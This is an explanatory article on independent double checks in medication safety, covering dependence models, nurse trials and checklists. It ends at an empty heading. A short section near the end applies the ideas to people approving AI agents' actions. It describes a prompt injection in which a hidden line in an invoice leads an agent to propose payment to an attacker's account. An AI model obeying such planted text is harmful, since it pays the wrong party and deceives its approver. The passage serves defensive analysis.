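# Independent double checks in medication safety, and whether people who approve AI agents' actions should rework them

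## What a double check is and how confirming differs from reworking

An independent double check is a safety procedure in which a second person works through a task from the original source, without knowing what the first person found, before the two compare results. Hospitals use it mostly for medicines that do serious harm in the wrong dose, such as insulin, heparin, opioids and chemotherapy. The reasoning is that anyone working alone will sometimes make a mistake, and a colleague who does the same work afresh will seldom make the same one. In practice, though, the second person often looks at the finished work and agrees with it, which is a different task. People who approve AI agents' actions now face a similar choice between looking over the proposed action and first working out what it should be.

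### One dose, from prescription to pump

Iacovides, Blandford and colleagues (2016), in *How external and internal resources influence user action*, interviewed 17 nurses at a large UK hospital and asked them to bring in charts they had worked from. One chart listed a dose of 420 mg of amikacin, an antibiotic that nurses can give into a vein. It comes as 500 mg in 2 ml of fluid, so the nurse has to convert the dose to millilitres: 420 ÷ 500 × 2 = 1.68 ml. The nurse draws up that volume, adds it to a bag of fluid, runs the fluid through the tubing to clear the air, connects the line to the patient and programs the pump. The pump needs a volume in millilitres, a time and a rate in millilitres per hour; the nurse enters two of the three and the pump calculates the third. Before the drug reaches the patient, someone has to write the dose, convert it to a volume, measure that volume and type numbers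 into the pump, and a decimal point can be misplaced at any of these four steps.

A second person checks the work at several points along this route. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a hospital where a pharmacist reviewed each prescription for suitability and safety, and a pharmacy checker later looked over the product, label and expiry date. On the ward, a second nurse usually arrives once the first has prepared the drug, and both sign the chart. The second nurse does not always go on to the bedside. Some nurses whom Iacovides and colleagues interviewed said the second check did not always include the values in the pump. An intensive care nurse pointed out that the colleague who had checked the drug might by then be in a side room with another patient.

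Hospital policies differ on the same point. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, found one trust that required a double check at every stage from cupboard to bedside and two that allowed a single check for most intravenous drugs. Under another trust's policy, the second signature was supposed to cover the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

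Pfeiffer, Gut and Schwappach (2018), in *Medication Safety in Oncology Care*, mapped the checks in the chemotherapy process at three Swiss hospitals, using the hospitals' guidelines and interviews with 15 staff about the process as designed. The hospitals placed the fewest checks at the prescribing stage and the most in the pharmacy, and nurses' double checks came most often just before they gave the drug. In one hospital, some chemotherapy tablets could go from prescription to patient with no required check. A nurse who checks late in the process receives every figure written earlier, so it matters a good deal which of those figures the nurse takes as given.

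### What the second person knows beforehand

In a single check, one person checks alone before acting. Most hospitals call it a double check when a second person also checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors, sets a stricter standard in *Independent Double Checks*. Two people must separately check the same parts of the work, and neither may know the other's result. In its model case, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, fills the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then goes back to the order, recalculates the dose without the pharmacist's figure and compares the answer with what the pharmacy sent.

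In ISMP's example of a double check done wrong, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague has now heard the drug and the dose, and knows that a competent person believes both are right. The colleague can also answer truthfully without opening the chart, because the syringe may well hold 5 units of insulin even if the doctor ordered something else. This is a primed double check, meaning that the second person checks after the first has shared information that may shape what the second sees. To make the check independent, the first nurse would hand over the chart, the vial and the syringe without stating the dose. ISMP recommends independent double checks only for selected high-risk tasks. When researchers watched nurses in a children's hospital, about 1% of the double checks that policy required were independent.

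Records seldom show whether the second person checked independently or only confirmed the first person's work, because both leave the same two signatures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* and noted that practice ranges from truly independent verification to joint or primed confirmation, while many studies count a documented second check as adherence.

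Priming matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. Someone who expects a label to read "5 units" may see "5 units" even if the label gives a different dose. Social loafing is a separate problem. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, published in Hospital + Healthcare, describes it as the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Each checker feels less accountable for the result, and two half-attentive checks may find no more errors than one careful check. Withholding the first checker's answer from the second helps against confirmation bias but does little about loafing, since both people still know that someone else is checking.

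Two further terms for this contrast also apply outside medicine. In confirm-only verification, the checker accepts or rejects a finished result or proposal without deriving it. In reconstruction, the checker works out the answer from the source before seeing the proposed one. The written procedure at a children's hospital that HSIB visited included something close to each. For a high-risk medicine, the second nurse started again from the prescription and went through the reference book, blood levels and allergies. For a low-risk medicine, the second nurse checked the prepared product against the prescription and the guide for giving it.

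### Comparing, calculating and judging

"Checking" covers several mental activities, and independence does not mean the same thing for all of them. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) sorts these activities by what the checker does with information.

The first activity is comparison, which means matching information from two sources, such as the label on an infusion bag and the prescription. Only this counts as a check in their framework, and a double check is the same comparison made twice, regardless of how many people are involved. One nurse who compares the label with the prescription on two occasions has done a double check. When two nurses each calculate a dose and then compare their answers once, that is a single check. A barcode scanner can also do a check.

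Calculating a flow rate or counting tablets is different, because it generates new information. A nurse who reads a prescription and realises that the drug needs a different diluting fluid is using professional knowledge, rather than a second document, to judge whether the order makes sense. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this a plausibility review.

A double check can be fully independent when people generate information, such as a tablet count. The second person counts the tablets and writes the number down before seeing the first person's number. In *Double-Checking*, David U (2003) likewise advises pharmacists to calculate "from scratch", without knowing how the first calculation was done or what the result was.

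A comparison cannot be fully independent, because a person who has read one item carries an expectation to the other. That expectation can be reduced but never removed. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest devices such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, which makes the number harder to take in at a glance. They do not think independence is important for a plausibility review. The reviewer should use as much knowledge as possible, in a quiet place and without interruption, whereas someone comparing two strings of digits does better not to think about what they mean. That is a reason to do the two jobs at different times, since a nurse in the rhythm of matching labels is poorly placed to ask whether the order was sensible.

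A case that U reprints from an ISMP bulletin shows how generating a figure differs from comparing two figures. A pharmacist correctly worked out that an infant needed 0.068 ml of interferon but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist redid the calculation and also got 0.068, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The error went through because the last step was a comparison and the second pharmacist already knew what the number should be. A checker who reworks a figure relies on their own expectation instead of a colleague's, and that can also mislead them.

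Ward instructions reflect the same limit, perhaps unintentionally. *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster from Shared Health, the health authority of Manitoba, Canada, tells the second practitioner to do all calculations without looking at the colleague's and then see whether they match. It tells them to check the drug, concentration and volume visually, after the colleague has prepared the medicine.

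Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the term "primed check" and instead describe what each procedure does to limit confirmation bias. They argue that every comparison primes the checker to some degree, so checks can't be sorted into primed and unprimed. Their reasoning is right, but the term still seems worth keeping for the narrower case in which a colleague supplies the answer. Hearing "5 units" from a trusted person adds that person's authority to the number, and the checker can end up relying on it instead of reading the chart. It is also far easier for an observer on a ward to record whether a nurse said the dose aloud than how strongly someone expected it.

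### A tenfold error

In this invented example, a child weighs 15 kg and needs 0.1 mg of a painkiller per kilogram, or 1.5 mg. The drug comes in 1 ml vials that hold 10 mg, so the right volume is 0.15 ml. The first nurse misplaces the decimal point, writes 1.5 ml on the syringe label and draws up that amount. The syringe now holds 15 mg, ten times the correct dose.

A second nurse who only compares will probably pass it. The syringe holds the 1.5 ml stated on the label, and the drug's name and the child's name match the prescription. The prescription also shows 1.5, but in milligrams. Comparison would have caught the wrong drug or the wrong child. To catch this error, the nurse would have to notice that the units differ and convert between them, which requires calculation as well as comparison.

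A nurse who calculates the volume before looking at the syringe takes the prescription and the vial, divides 1.5 by 10 and writes down 0.15 ml. This differs from the volume in the syringe by a factor of ten, so the nurse will notice the error unless they misread the syringe as the second pharmacist misread the screen.

Plausibility review might work too. A nurse who often gives this drug to small children would be startled by 1.5 ml and might ask why one child needed two vials, but a nurse new to the drug would have no basis for judging the amount. Even a nurse with a well-founded doubt can be reassured. In the case HSIB investigated, a nurse remarked on a "whacking" dose of a blood thinner for a four-year-old, but the child still received it because a note on the record mentioned a discussion with the blood specialists.

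If the prescriber makes the same slip and enters 15 mg instead of 1.5 mg, comparing the syringe with the prescription won't reveal the error. Nor will calculating the volume independently from the prescription, because both nurses will start from the wrong dose and get 1.5 ml. Reworking the calculation helps only if it starts from the child's weight and the dose in a reference book. The blood-thinner error also began with the prescription. The doctor meant 1,500 units, but the electronic prescription was for 15,000. HSIB's adviser judged that the successive checks were not independent, partly because staff made them against that same electronic record. The adviser also distinguished "checking" that a syringe matches the prescription from "verification" that the prescription is appropriate by an outside standard.

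If the error happens at the pump instead, so that the syringe is right but the rate is ten times too high, recalculating the volume won't catch it. Someone has to compare the pump's display with the intended rate at the bedside. So a hospital that asks for an independent check has to specify which source the second person should start from and which number they should check against it.

### The same choice with AI agents

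An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions as well as producing text. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model reads the user's instruction and any material the task involves, such as emails, web pages or files, then outputs the next step, which might be to run a command, send a message or pay an account. Other software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another. An approval prompt pauses this loop by showing a step to a person, the approver, who must accept or reject it before it takes effect.

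In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the material an agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction, so the agent follows someone other than its user. Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has hidden a line in the invoice file saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent proposes a payment with the right amount and name but the wrong account, and it looks like any other payment on the approver's screen.

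An approver who reads that prompt and clicks "accept" has usually done a plausibility review, since they can compare the proposal only with a general sense of what such payments look like. An approver who checks the details against the invoice has made a comparison, but with the document the attacker altered, much as the nurses compared syringes with a mistaken prescription. To reconstruct the action, the approver would take the account number from the company's own supplier records and the amount from the purchase order, write both down, and only then look at what the agent proposed. This takes longer than the other two checks, and it is less straightforward than recalculating a dose, because a dose has one right volume while several different commands may all do what the user wanted.

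An approver can inspect the agent's proposal or first work out the intended action. Choosing between these is hardest in military use, where approvals may have to be fast and an adversary may have tampered with what the agent reads.

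## How much a second checker can add: the probabilities

The usual argument for a second checker multiplies the chance that a dose contains an error by the chance that the checker misses it. In ISMP's version, 100 of every 1,000 doses contain an error and an independent double check finds 95% of the errors, so 5 doses are still wrong afterwards. The 95% comes from pharmacy studies, and ISMP's table also lists much lower detection rates, one of them 15%.

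The arithmetic is correct if the second person finds 95% of the first person's errors. But if a researcher measured the 95% on a different set of errors, such as ones planted for a test, multiplying assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to whatever misled the first person. If both people tend to go wrong on the same doses, more than 5 errors will get through, possibly far more.

An example in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) shows how large the mistake can be when two failures are wrongly treated as independent. An operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and the system works if at least one of them is open. The chance of forgetting each valve is 1 in 100, so multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgetting both. But if the valves are side by side and an operator who forgets one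 always forgets the other, the chance of forgetting both is 1 in 100, and the second valve adds no protection against forgetting.

### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to help engineers estimate how human error affects safety systems in nuclear plants. The final edition came out in 1983, and the method is called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. When one person checks another's work, the analyst needs the probability that the checker fails given that the first person has already failed. The handbook advises calculating this from records of both people's performance, but such records seldom exist. An analyst may know how accurately the first person works but have no data on the checker.

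For those cases, Swain and Guttmann simplified dependence into five levels. In their formulas, N is the basic miss probability, the share of errors the checker would miss if the first person's failure didn't influence the check. The table applies the formulas to ISMP's example, where N is 0.05 and 10% of doses start out wrong.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses an error | With N = 0.05 | Doses still wrong |
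|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0975 | about 1.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.186 | 1.9% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.525 | 5.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The three middle formulas have the same form. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write it as a weighted average of complete dependence, where a miss is certain, and zero dependence, where the probability of a miss is N. If a is the weight on complete dependence, the checker misses an error with probability a + (1 − a)N. The weight is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. A highly dependent checker behaves like someone who repeats the first person's failure on a random half of errors and does as well on the rest as anyone working alone.

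In this model, making a dependent checker more skilled helps very little. Suppose training cuts N from 0.05 to 0.01. The share of doses still wrong falls from 0.5% to 0.1% with zero dependence, but only from 5.25% to 5.05% with high dependence. A hospital with high dependence would gain much more by making the second check more independent of the first.

But the values of a are guesses. Swain and Guttmann considered setting the middle levels at roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters, but this made the step from zero to low dependence too large. They chose the present values, which they called interim, because the results seemed believable for work in nuclear plants. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used these values unchanged for more than four decades, although the values had no documented technical basis. The NRC published a newer model in 2021 that traces how a first failure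 changes the circumstances of later actions, but Yang and Park report that the field still relies on the THERP equations. The table is therefore useful for seeing how steeply the benefit of a check falls as dependence rises, but a hospital can't use it to find out which row describes its own nurses.

### Where dependence comes from

Swain and Guttmann explain dependence with a tax return. A customer gives a tax firm a record of expenses that is wrong but believable. The dependence is complete because the firm has no other source for the expenses, so its return will be wrong even if its arithmetic is perfect. If the customer also prepares a separate return, any arithmetic slips in it should be unrelated to the firm's.

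When people check their own tax returns, the check can be more or less dependent on their first attempt. Someone who adds up a column twice from top to bottom will probably repeat a mistake. Adding upwards the second time helps, but a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 may look like an 8 again. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the same reader will still tend to misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way.

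How independent two checkers are depends on the type of error as well as on the people. Two nurses may be independent when they calculate a volume but completely dependent when both start from the same wrong prescription.

ISMP similarly distinguishes errors by where they begin. An endogenous error arises within a person, from a random lapse such as miscalculating a dose. An exogenous error arises from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label or an unclear display. A second person doing the same work will rarely make the same random slip, but a label that misled the first person is often still there to mislead the second, even when they work independently.

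In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 vials have misleading labels. Two nurses read every label without speaking to each other. Each misreads a random half of the misleading labels and none of the others, and when both misread a label, they make the same mistake. Each nurse is therefore wrong on 50 vials, an error rate of 5%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 2.5 vials. They will both be wrong on about 25, ten times the prediction, because all their mistakes fall among the same 100 labels. This happens even though their check meets ISMP's standard for independence.

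Whether reworking a dose helps depends on where the error came from. Reworking exposes a random slip because the second nurse will almost never make the same one. If the error came from the surroundings, reworking from the same label or order may reproduce it, and catching it takes a different source or method. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a manual double check for confirming the drug, dose and patient at the bedside, but suggests an independent double check to catch wrongly programmed pumps and mixed-up lines.

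Priming makes the two people's errors dependent even when the first error is a random slip, because it exposes the second person to the first person's wrong figure. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checks in high-hazard industries, lists priming among the reasons that checks fail.

Trust can have the same effect even when nobody speaks. Swain and Guttmann note that a checker who thinks an operator is reliable expects the work to be right, and often misses an error in plain view. A checker may take extra care with a novice. NRC guidance on SPAR-H, a later method that borrows THERP's five levels, treats dependence as likely when the checker stands beside the operator, the two know and trust each other, and the checker has no form to work through. For larger groups of tasks, the guidance attributes dependence to a misunderstanding of the situation that carries over from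 one action to the next. New information can correct the misunderstanding, and a lapse of time or a change of place may help.

Adding more checkers runs into the same difficulty. In an experiment with electronics assembly workers that Swain and Guttmann describe, the first inspection found 45% of the defects and each of the next two found about 15% more. If every inspection had independently found 45% of the remaining defects, the second would have found about 25% of the original total. Part of the shortfall may be because some defects are harder to see and inspectors tend to find the easy ones first. Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers in a real plant to do worse, because they would expect to find nothing and might regard the job as "make-work". They advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task. In Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks,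 double checks and independent checks*, a consultant retells a story from the process industries about a site that reached seven checks of the same thing, all done together, before anyone looked for another solution.

### When the first person relies on the second

The calculations so far assume that the first person works just as well when someone else will check afterwards. Social loafing, which later sections examine through experiments, would make that assumption false.

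Suppose a nurse who checks alone finds 70 of 100 errors, but finds only 50 when a colleague will check afterward. The colleague must then find 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, for the pair to match one nurse working alone. In general, if the first person's detection rate is A alone and B when a partner follows, the partner must find at least (A − B) / (1 − B) of the remaining errors for the pair to break even.

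If the colleague is independent and finds half of the remaining errors, 25 are left. That is a small improvement on the single nurse's 30, for twice the work. Dependence can remove that gain. With N = 0.5, THERP's formula for moderate dependence gives a miss rate of 57%, which leaves about 29 errors. High dependence gives a miss rate of 75% and leaves between 37 and 38, more than the single nurse left. In this example, neither problem alone would make the pair worse than one nurse, but the two together do when dependence is high.

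Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that people might work more reliably without a checker. For that to happen, the operator's error rate would have to rise by more than the checker could make up for, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. For routine checks with a written list, they assumed that the checker misses 10% of errors, so the operator would have to make ten times as many errors before the pair did worse. The argument depends heavily on that 10%. If the checker misses half the errors, the operator only has to make twice as many. Watson and Sides disagree, saying that in some cases dependency makes two people perform worse than one. They also note that industries trust human checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

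### What researchers can measure

Researchers can measure several of these quantities. They can estimate the first person's error rate by observing the work and comparing each dose with the correct one. They can measure loafing by randomly assigning people to check alone or to check before a partner does, then comparing how many errors they find.

Dependence is harder to measure because it requires a count of the errors that both people missed, which ward records don't contain. An error that two nurses overlook leaves the same pair of signatures as a correct dose, so 19 recorded catches could come from 20 errors or from 40. To count the missed errors, someone outside the check has to establish the right answer for each dose.

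With such a count, Yang and Park's formula gives the degree of dependence, a. If the first person fails w times and the second also fails on m of those occasions, a = (m/w − N) / (1 − N). Suppose the first nurse makes 100 errors and the second misses 30 of them, while a checker working independently would miss 5% (N = 0.05). Then a is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 26%, which falls between THERP's moderate and high levels.

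Yang and Park tried the formula on student operators who ran a start-up procedure on a simplified nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of a ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which both actions failed, so the figures are very uncertain. Each student also performed both actions in a pair, so the results are a poor guide to how one nurse checks another. Yang and Park couldn't observe N, the independent error rate, because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in the experiment. They borrowed a value of 0.001 from SPAR-H instead.

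A hospital study would need to test checkers on naturally occurring errors, without showing them the first person's result. Planted errors are easier to count, but they may not stem from the confusing labels or wrong orders that cause errors on a real ward. A detection rate from planted errors can therefore be close to what we would expect if the two checks were independent, yet overstate how many real errors the same checker would find.

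THERP's miss rates for checkers rest on considerable judgement. Swain and Guttmann put the rate at 20% for routine checks without written materials, 10% for routine checks with them, 5% for an unusual one-off check and 1% when the checker does something hands-on, such as taking a separate measurement. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies in which factory inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. The drop from 10% to 1% is therefore weaker evidence for reworking over looking than it would be if the rates had been measured.

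## Simulation trials with nurses

Ward records leave out some errors, but in a simulation researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know how many there were and how many got past both nurses. In March 2026, a team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Australia published a randomised trial that used this method to compare independent double checks with single checks. Westbrook wrote in Hospital + Healthcare that it was the first study to test whether independence improves error detection.

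### The 2026 trial

The team recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. Each pair gave medicines under both procedures, so differences in skill between nurses were unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the procedure. The researchers randomised the order of the procedures and which set of medicines went with each. For an independent double check, each nurse separately went through the "five rights", a standard nursing list that covers the patient, drug, dose, route and time.

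The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error, which they did 72.2% of the time. The table gives the detection rates for each procedure, split by whether the nurses had at least five years of clinical experience.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
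| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

The ratio of 1.11 is adjusted for other factors. It means that pairs found 11% more errors than single checkers, and the confidence interval means that the data are consistent with an advantage of 1% to 21%. The raw percentages give a larger ratio of about 1.17. The double check also took an average of 4.96 minutes longer per set of medicines (95% confidence interval 2.10 to 7.83).

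All of the benefit came from the experienced nurses. Among the less experienced, the pairs' raw detection rate was six percentage points lower than the single checkers', but the adjusted ratio is close to 1 and the difference could easily be chance. The contrast between experienced and less experienced nurses is harder to attribute to chance, since their confidence intervals meet only at 1.11. But it comes from a secondary analysis, and nobody can randomly assign experience. More experienced nurses may also differ in their training, the wards they work on or how they get on with a partner.

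Nurses early in their careers found more errors alone than experienced nurses did, and Westbrook reports that this difference was statistically significant. Experienced nurses missed 37% of the errors and newer nurses missed 27%, so experienced nurses had more to gain from a partner. That could explain why newer nurses would benefit less from a partner, but not why they didn't benefit at all.

### Pairs found more, but each nurse may have found less

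Westbrook's article says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, which seems to contradict the trial's main result that pairs found more. Both can be true if the 10% describes individual nurses. The article offers the figure as evidence of social loafing, which the trial measured by comparing what a nurse found in single checks with what a nurse found as the first checker of a pair. The 77.7% is what the two nurses in a pair found together. A first checker can find fewer errors than a lone nurse while the pair finds more, as long as the second checker catches enough of the errors the first one misses.

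Nurses working alone in the trial found an average of 66.3% of errors. If a nurse found 10% fewer than that as first checker, she would find about 60%. To reach the pairs' average of 77.7%, the second nurse would have to find another 18% of all the errors, or a little under half of those the first nurse missed.

The effect was largest among the newer nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher in single checks than when they were first checkers. If that figure applies to their raw single-check rate of 73%, they found about 58% of errors as first checkers and missed 42%. By the break-even formula given earlier, the second nurse had to find about 36% of the remaining errors for the pair to match one nurse working alone. The pair's raw total of 67% implies that the second nurse found about 22% of them. This looks like the earlier invented example, in which the first person eases off and the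 second doesn't catch enough to compensate.

Loafing is still an interpretation, because the researchers counted errors found and did not measure effort. A first checker could also find fewer errors because they feel uneasy working beside a colleague, or because they hurry when someone is waiting. Studies that recorded effort provide stronger evidence of loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two in which people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant. In both studies, people cross-checked less in a team of two than alone.

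### How much the second nurse added

The trial's percentages also allow a rough estimate of dependence. The figures below are calculated from the published averages, not measured in the trial.

A nurse who finds 66.3% of errors misses 33.7%. If a second nurse had the same skill and the two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), and the pair would find about 89%. The actual pairs found 77.7% and missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in each pair did as well as a nurse working alone, the second missed about two-thirds of the errors that the first missed (22.3 of every 33.7), compared with one-third if their misses had been unrelated.

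Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of about 49% for these figures, almost exactly what Swain and Guttmann guessed for their high level. The figures also considerably weaken the standard argument for double checks. In ISMP's example, if the second nurse caught only a third of the wrong doses the first let through, about 66 would remain instead of 5.

The same calculation for experienced nurses predicts 86% for two unrelated checkers, close to the 82.5% that actual pairs achieved. For newer nurses, it predicts 93%, but actual pairs achieved only 67%. Dependence alone could not make a pair do worse than a single nurse, because even a second nurse who repeats all of the first nurse's misses leaves the total unchanged. If the newer pairs really did worse, the first nurse must have worked less well than a nurse working alone.

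These estimates are fragile because they use the raw rates and assume that the first checker works as well in a pair as alone. The adjusted ratio of 1.11 would put the pair nearer 74%, which implies more dependence. If the first nurse finds 10% fewer errors in a pair, the second misses about 55% of the remaining errors instead of 66%, so some of the apparent dependence comes from the first nurse loafing.

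The biggest difficulty is that some errors are harder to spot than others. Imagine 100 planted errors, 20 of which no nurse would ever notice. Each nurse finds about 83% of the other 80, which gives an individual rate of 66.3%. If two nurses' misses on those 80 were unrelated, together they would find about 78 of the 100. This matches the trial's result without any loafing or any influence of one nurse on the other. Researchers can't tell this explanation from the social ones using only an average rate for pairs. They would need the results for each error to see whether pairs kept missing the same few.

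Making each nurse accountable for their own result might improve a hospital's checks if the nurses rely on each other, but it won't help with errors that neither nurse can see.

### What the trial supports

Westbrook's team concluded that independent double checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy because its benefits are inconsistent, it takes time and it is prone to social loafing. They suggested that strengthening nurses' single checks and supporting their clinical judgement might work better and be easier to adopt widely. The first conclusion follows fairly well from the results. Nurses in the trial also overwhelmingly reported that they could not do such checks on a busy ward. Even if the checks work in a laboratory, they have no benefit on wards where staff do not carry them out.

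The second conclusion goes beyond what the trial showed, because the trial did not test any way of strengthening single checks. Westbrook's article uses the trial to argue against mandatory double checking, but the trial fits that argument poorly because the pairs found more errors overall. The article's stronger evidence is about the checks nurses perform on wards, which are hardly ever independent.

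The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of independence. It compared two people checking separately with one person checking alone, and had no group in which the second nurse heard the answer first. The 11% gain could therefore come from independence or simply from having a second person check. A trial that included such a group could separate the two, and hospitals could then judge whether keeping the second nurse uninformed is worth the effort.

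### Smaller trials give different answers

Other simulations suggest that a second nurse adds more. In one simulation at a UK children's hospital, 21 nurses prepared and gave medicines both alone and in pairs. The scenarios contained prescribing errors and drugs that were unsafe for the particular patient. Nurses working alone detected 49 of 76 problems (64%), and pairs detected 37 of 42 (88%). Two independent checkers who each detected 64% of problems would together detect about 87%, so the results show no sign of dependence between the paired nurses' checks. Pairs took about as long as nurses working alone, whereas pairs in the 2026 trial took several minutes longer.

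Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated adult patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They assigned 22 pairs to a single check and 21 to a double check, and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. According to ISMP's table of the results, single checks caught the wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it every time. For the wrong dose, the rates were 9% and 33%.

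Those percentages come from a small sample. The dose result compares 2 of 22 pairs with 7 of 21, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to a literature review by NursingCenter (2019). Four of the pairs assigned to a single check did a double check anyway, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

In both comparisons, the double-checking pairs did better than the rates expected from two unrelated checkers, which are 79% for the vial and 17% for the dose. With about 20 pairs in each group, this may be luck. Two people who can talk may also do better than the multiplication predicts, because a remark from one may prompt the other to look again. Together with the 2026 trial, the results suggest that the dependence between two nurses is anywhere from none to about half, with the largest study at the higher, less favourable end.

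Pfeiffer and colleagues criticise the Douglass trial on other grounds. Nurses could identify the wrong vial by comparison, but to recognise the wrong dose they had to judge from their own knowledge whether it was plausible. Pfeiffer and colleagues think this may be the main reason that nurses found fewer dose errors than vial errors. They also note that the single-check and double-check scenarios used different drugs. This difference weakens the comparison between one nurse and two, since pairs may have done better because their drug was more familiar.

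The criticism seems right about the vial, but nurses can catch a wrong weight-based dose without relying on their sense of what is normal. They can calculate the correct dose from the patient's weight and a reference dose per kilogram. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error, so having a second person present did not reliably lead to that calculation. A hospital that wants the calculation done would have to ask for it as a separate step.

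The mix of planted errors can therefore determine a trial's headline figure. Double checks would have looked close to perfect if Douglass and colleagues had planted only wrong vials, but would have appeared to miss two errors in three if they had planted only wrong doses. The 72.2% in the 2026 trial is also an average over the errors the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to results on a ward with a different mix.

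### What a checklist can and cannot prompt

A 2010 experiment in Toronto, which ISMP also cites, studied only the second nurse and tested which instructions helped that nurse find errors. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit worked in a laboratory furnished like their own clinic, with actors as patients and frequent interruptions. Another actor, playing a colleague, programmed the infusion pumps. Each nurse checked 14 pumps, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one.

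The existing checklist had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband, but when the researchers watched nurses on the unit for 30 hours, they saw that nurses did not routinely do it. The revised checklist made the comparison an item in the list and named the details to match. Nurses detected 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors (15%) with the old checklist and 16 of 20 (80%) with the revised one. Checks did not take measurably longer, even though the nurse now had to walk to the bedside. They averaged 1 minute 55 seconds with the revised checklist and 2 minutes 16 seconds with the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

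Vaguer instructions were less effective. Both checklists included an instruction to compare the label with the original order, but without specifying which details, and nurses caught only 45% of mismatches with the old checklist and 60% with the new one. The new checklist also had a stop sign with the question of whether the order made sense given everything the nurse knew. The researchers added it to help with clinical decision errors, where the pump, label and order all agree but the order is wrong for the patient. Nurses caught none of these errors with either checklist.

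Pfeiffer and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it hard to switch immediately from matching items to reflecting on them. The Toronto researchers reached a similar view and suggested removing the reflective work from the checklist. Nurses can detect orders that are wrong for a patient, since those in the UK simulation found most of the planted ones. The UK nurses were preparing and giving the medicine themselves, while the Toronto nurses were filling in a form about a colleague's pump. Someone doing the whole task may be more likely to think about its purpose than someone verifying the end of it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results.

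The experiment also tested a way to make the check more independent. The unit had designed its original form so that the second nurse would copy the settings from the pump before reading the order, and so would not know what to expect on the screen. But the first items on the form were the total dose and the duration, which appeared only on the label and the order. Nurses therefore read the label and the order first, so they knew what the pump should display before they looked at it. The revised form followed the sequence of the pump's prompts, so a nurse could fill in the first six items from the screen alone.

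The researchers expected this to help nurses detect more pump errors, but it didn't. Nurses caught about 90% with the old form and 80% with the new one, and the difference was not significant. The researchers thought they had only moved the confirmation bias. A nurse who copied a wrong rate from the screen might then misread the order as showing the same rate.

This is one of the few direct tests of whether the sequence of a check matters, and the result is discouraging. However, the nurses copied down the pump's settings without first working out from the order what they should be, so the trial did not test reconstruction. Nurses were also already catching 90% of the pump errors, which left little room for improvement, and ten nurses are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

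In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a more recent simulation, hospital staff typically skipped most of a double check even though the exercise was about safety. They prepared and gave an opioid in a setting with eight planted errors and hazards, and identified or avoided a median of six. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the electronic record. The median participant completed one of the double check's seven items. The most common was the dose, which 48% checked, and fewer than 30% completed any one of the others.

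Physicians were more likely to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe. People with the same training tend to overlook the same kinds of error, so a pair from different professions might share fewer blind spots. None of these simulations compared such a pair with two nurses.

### From planted errors to real ones

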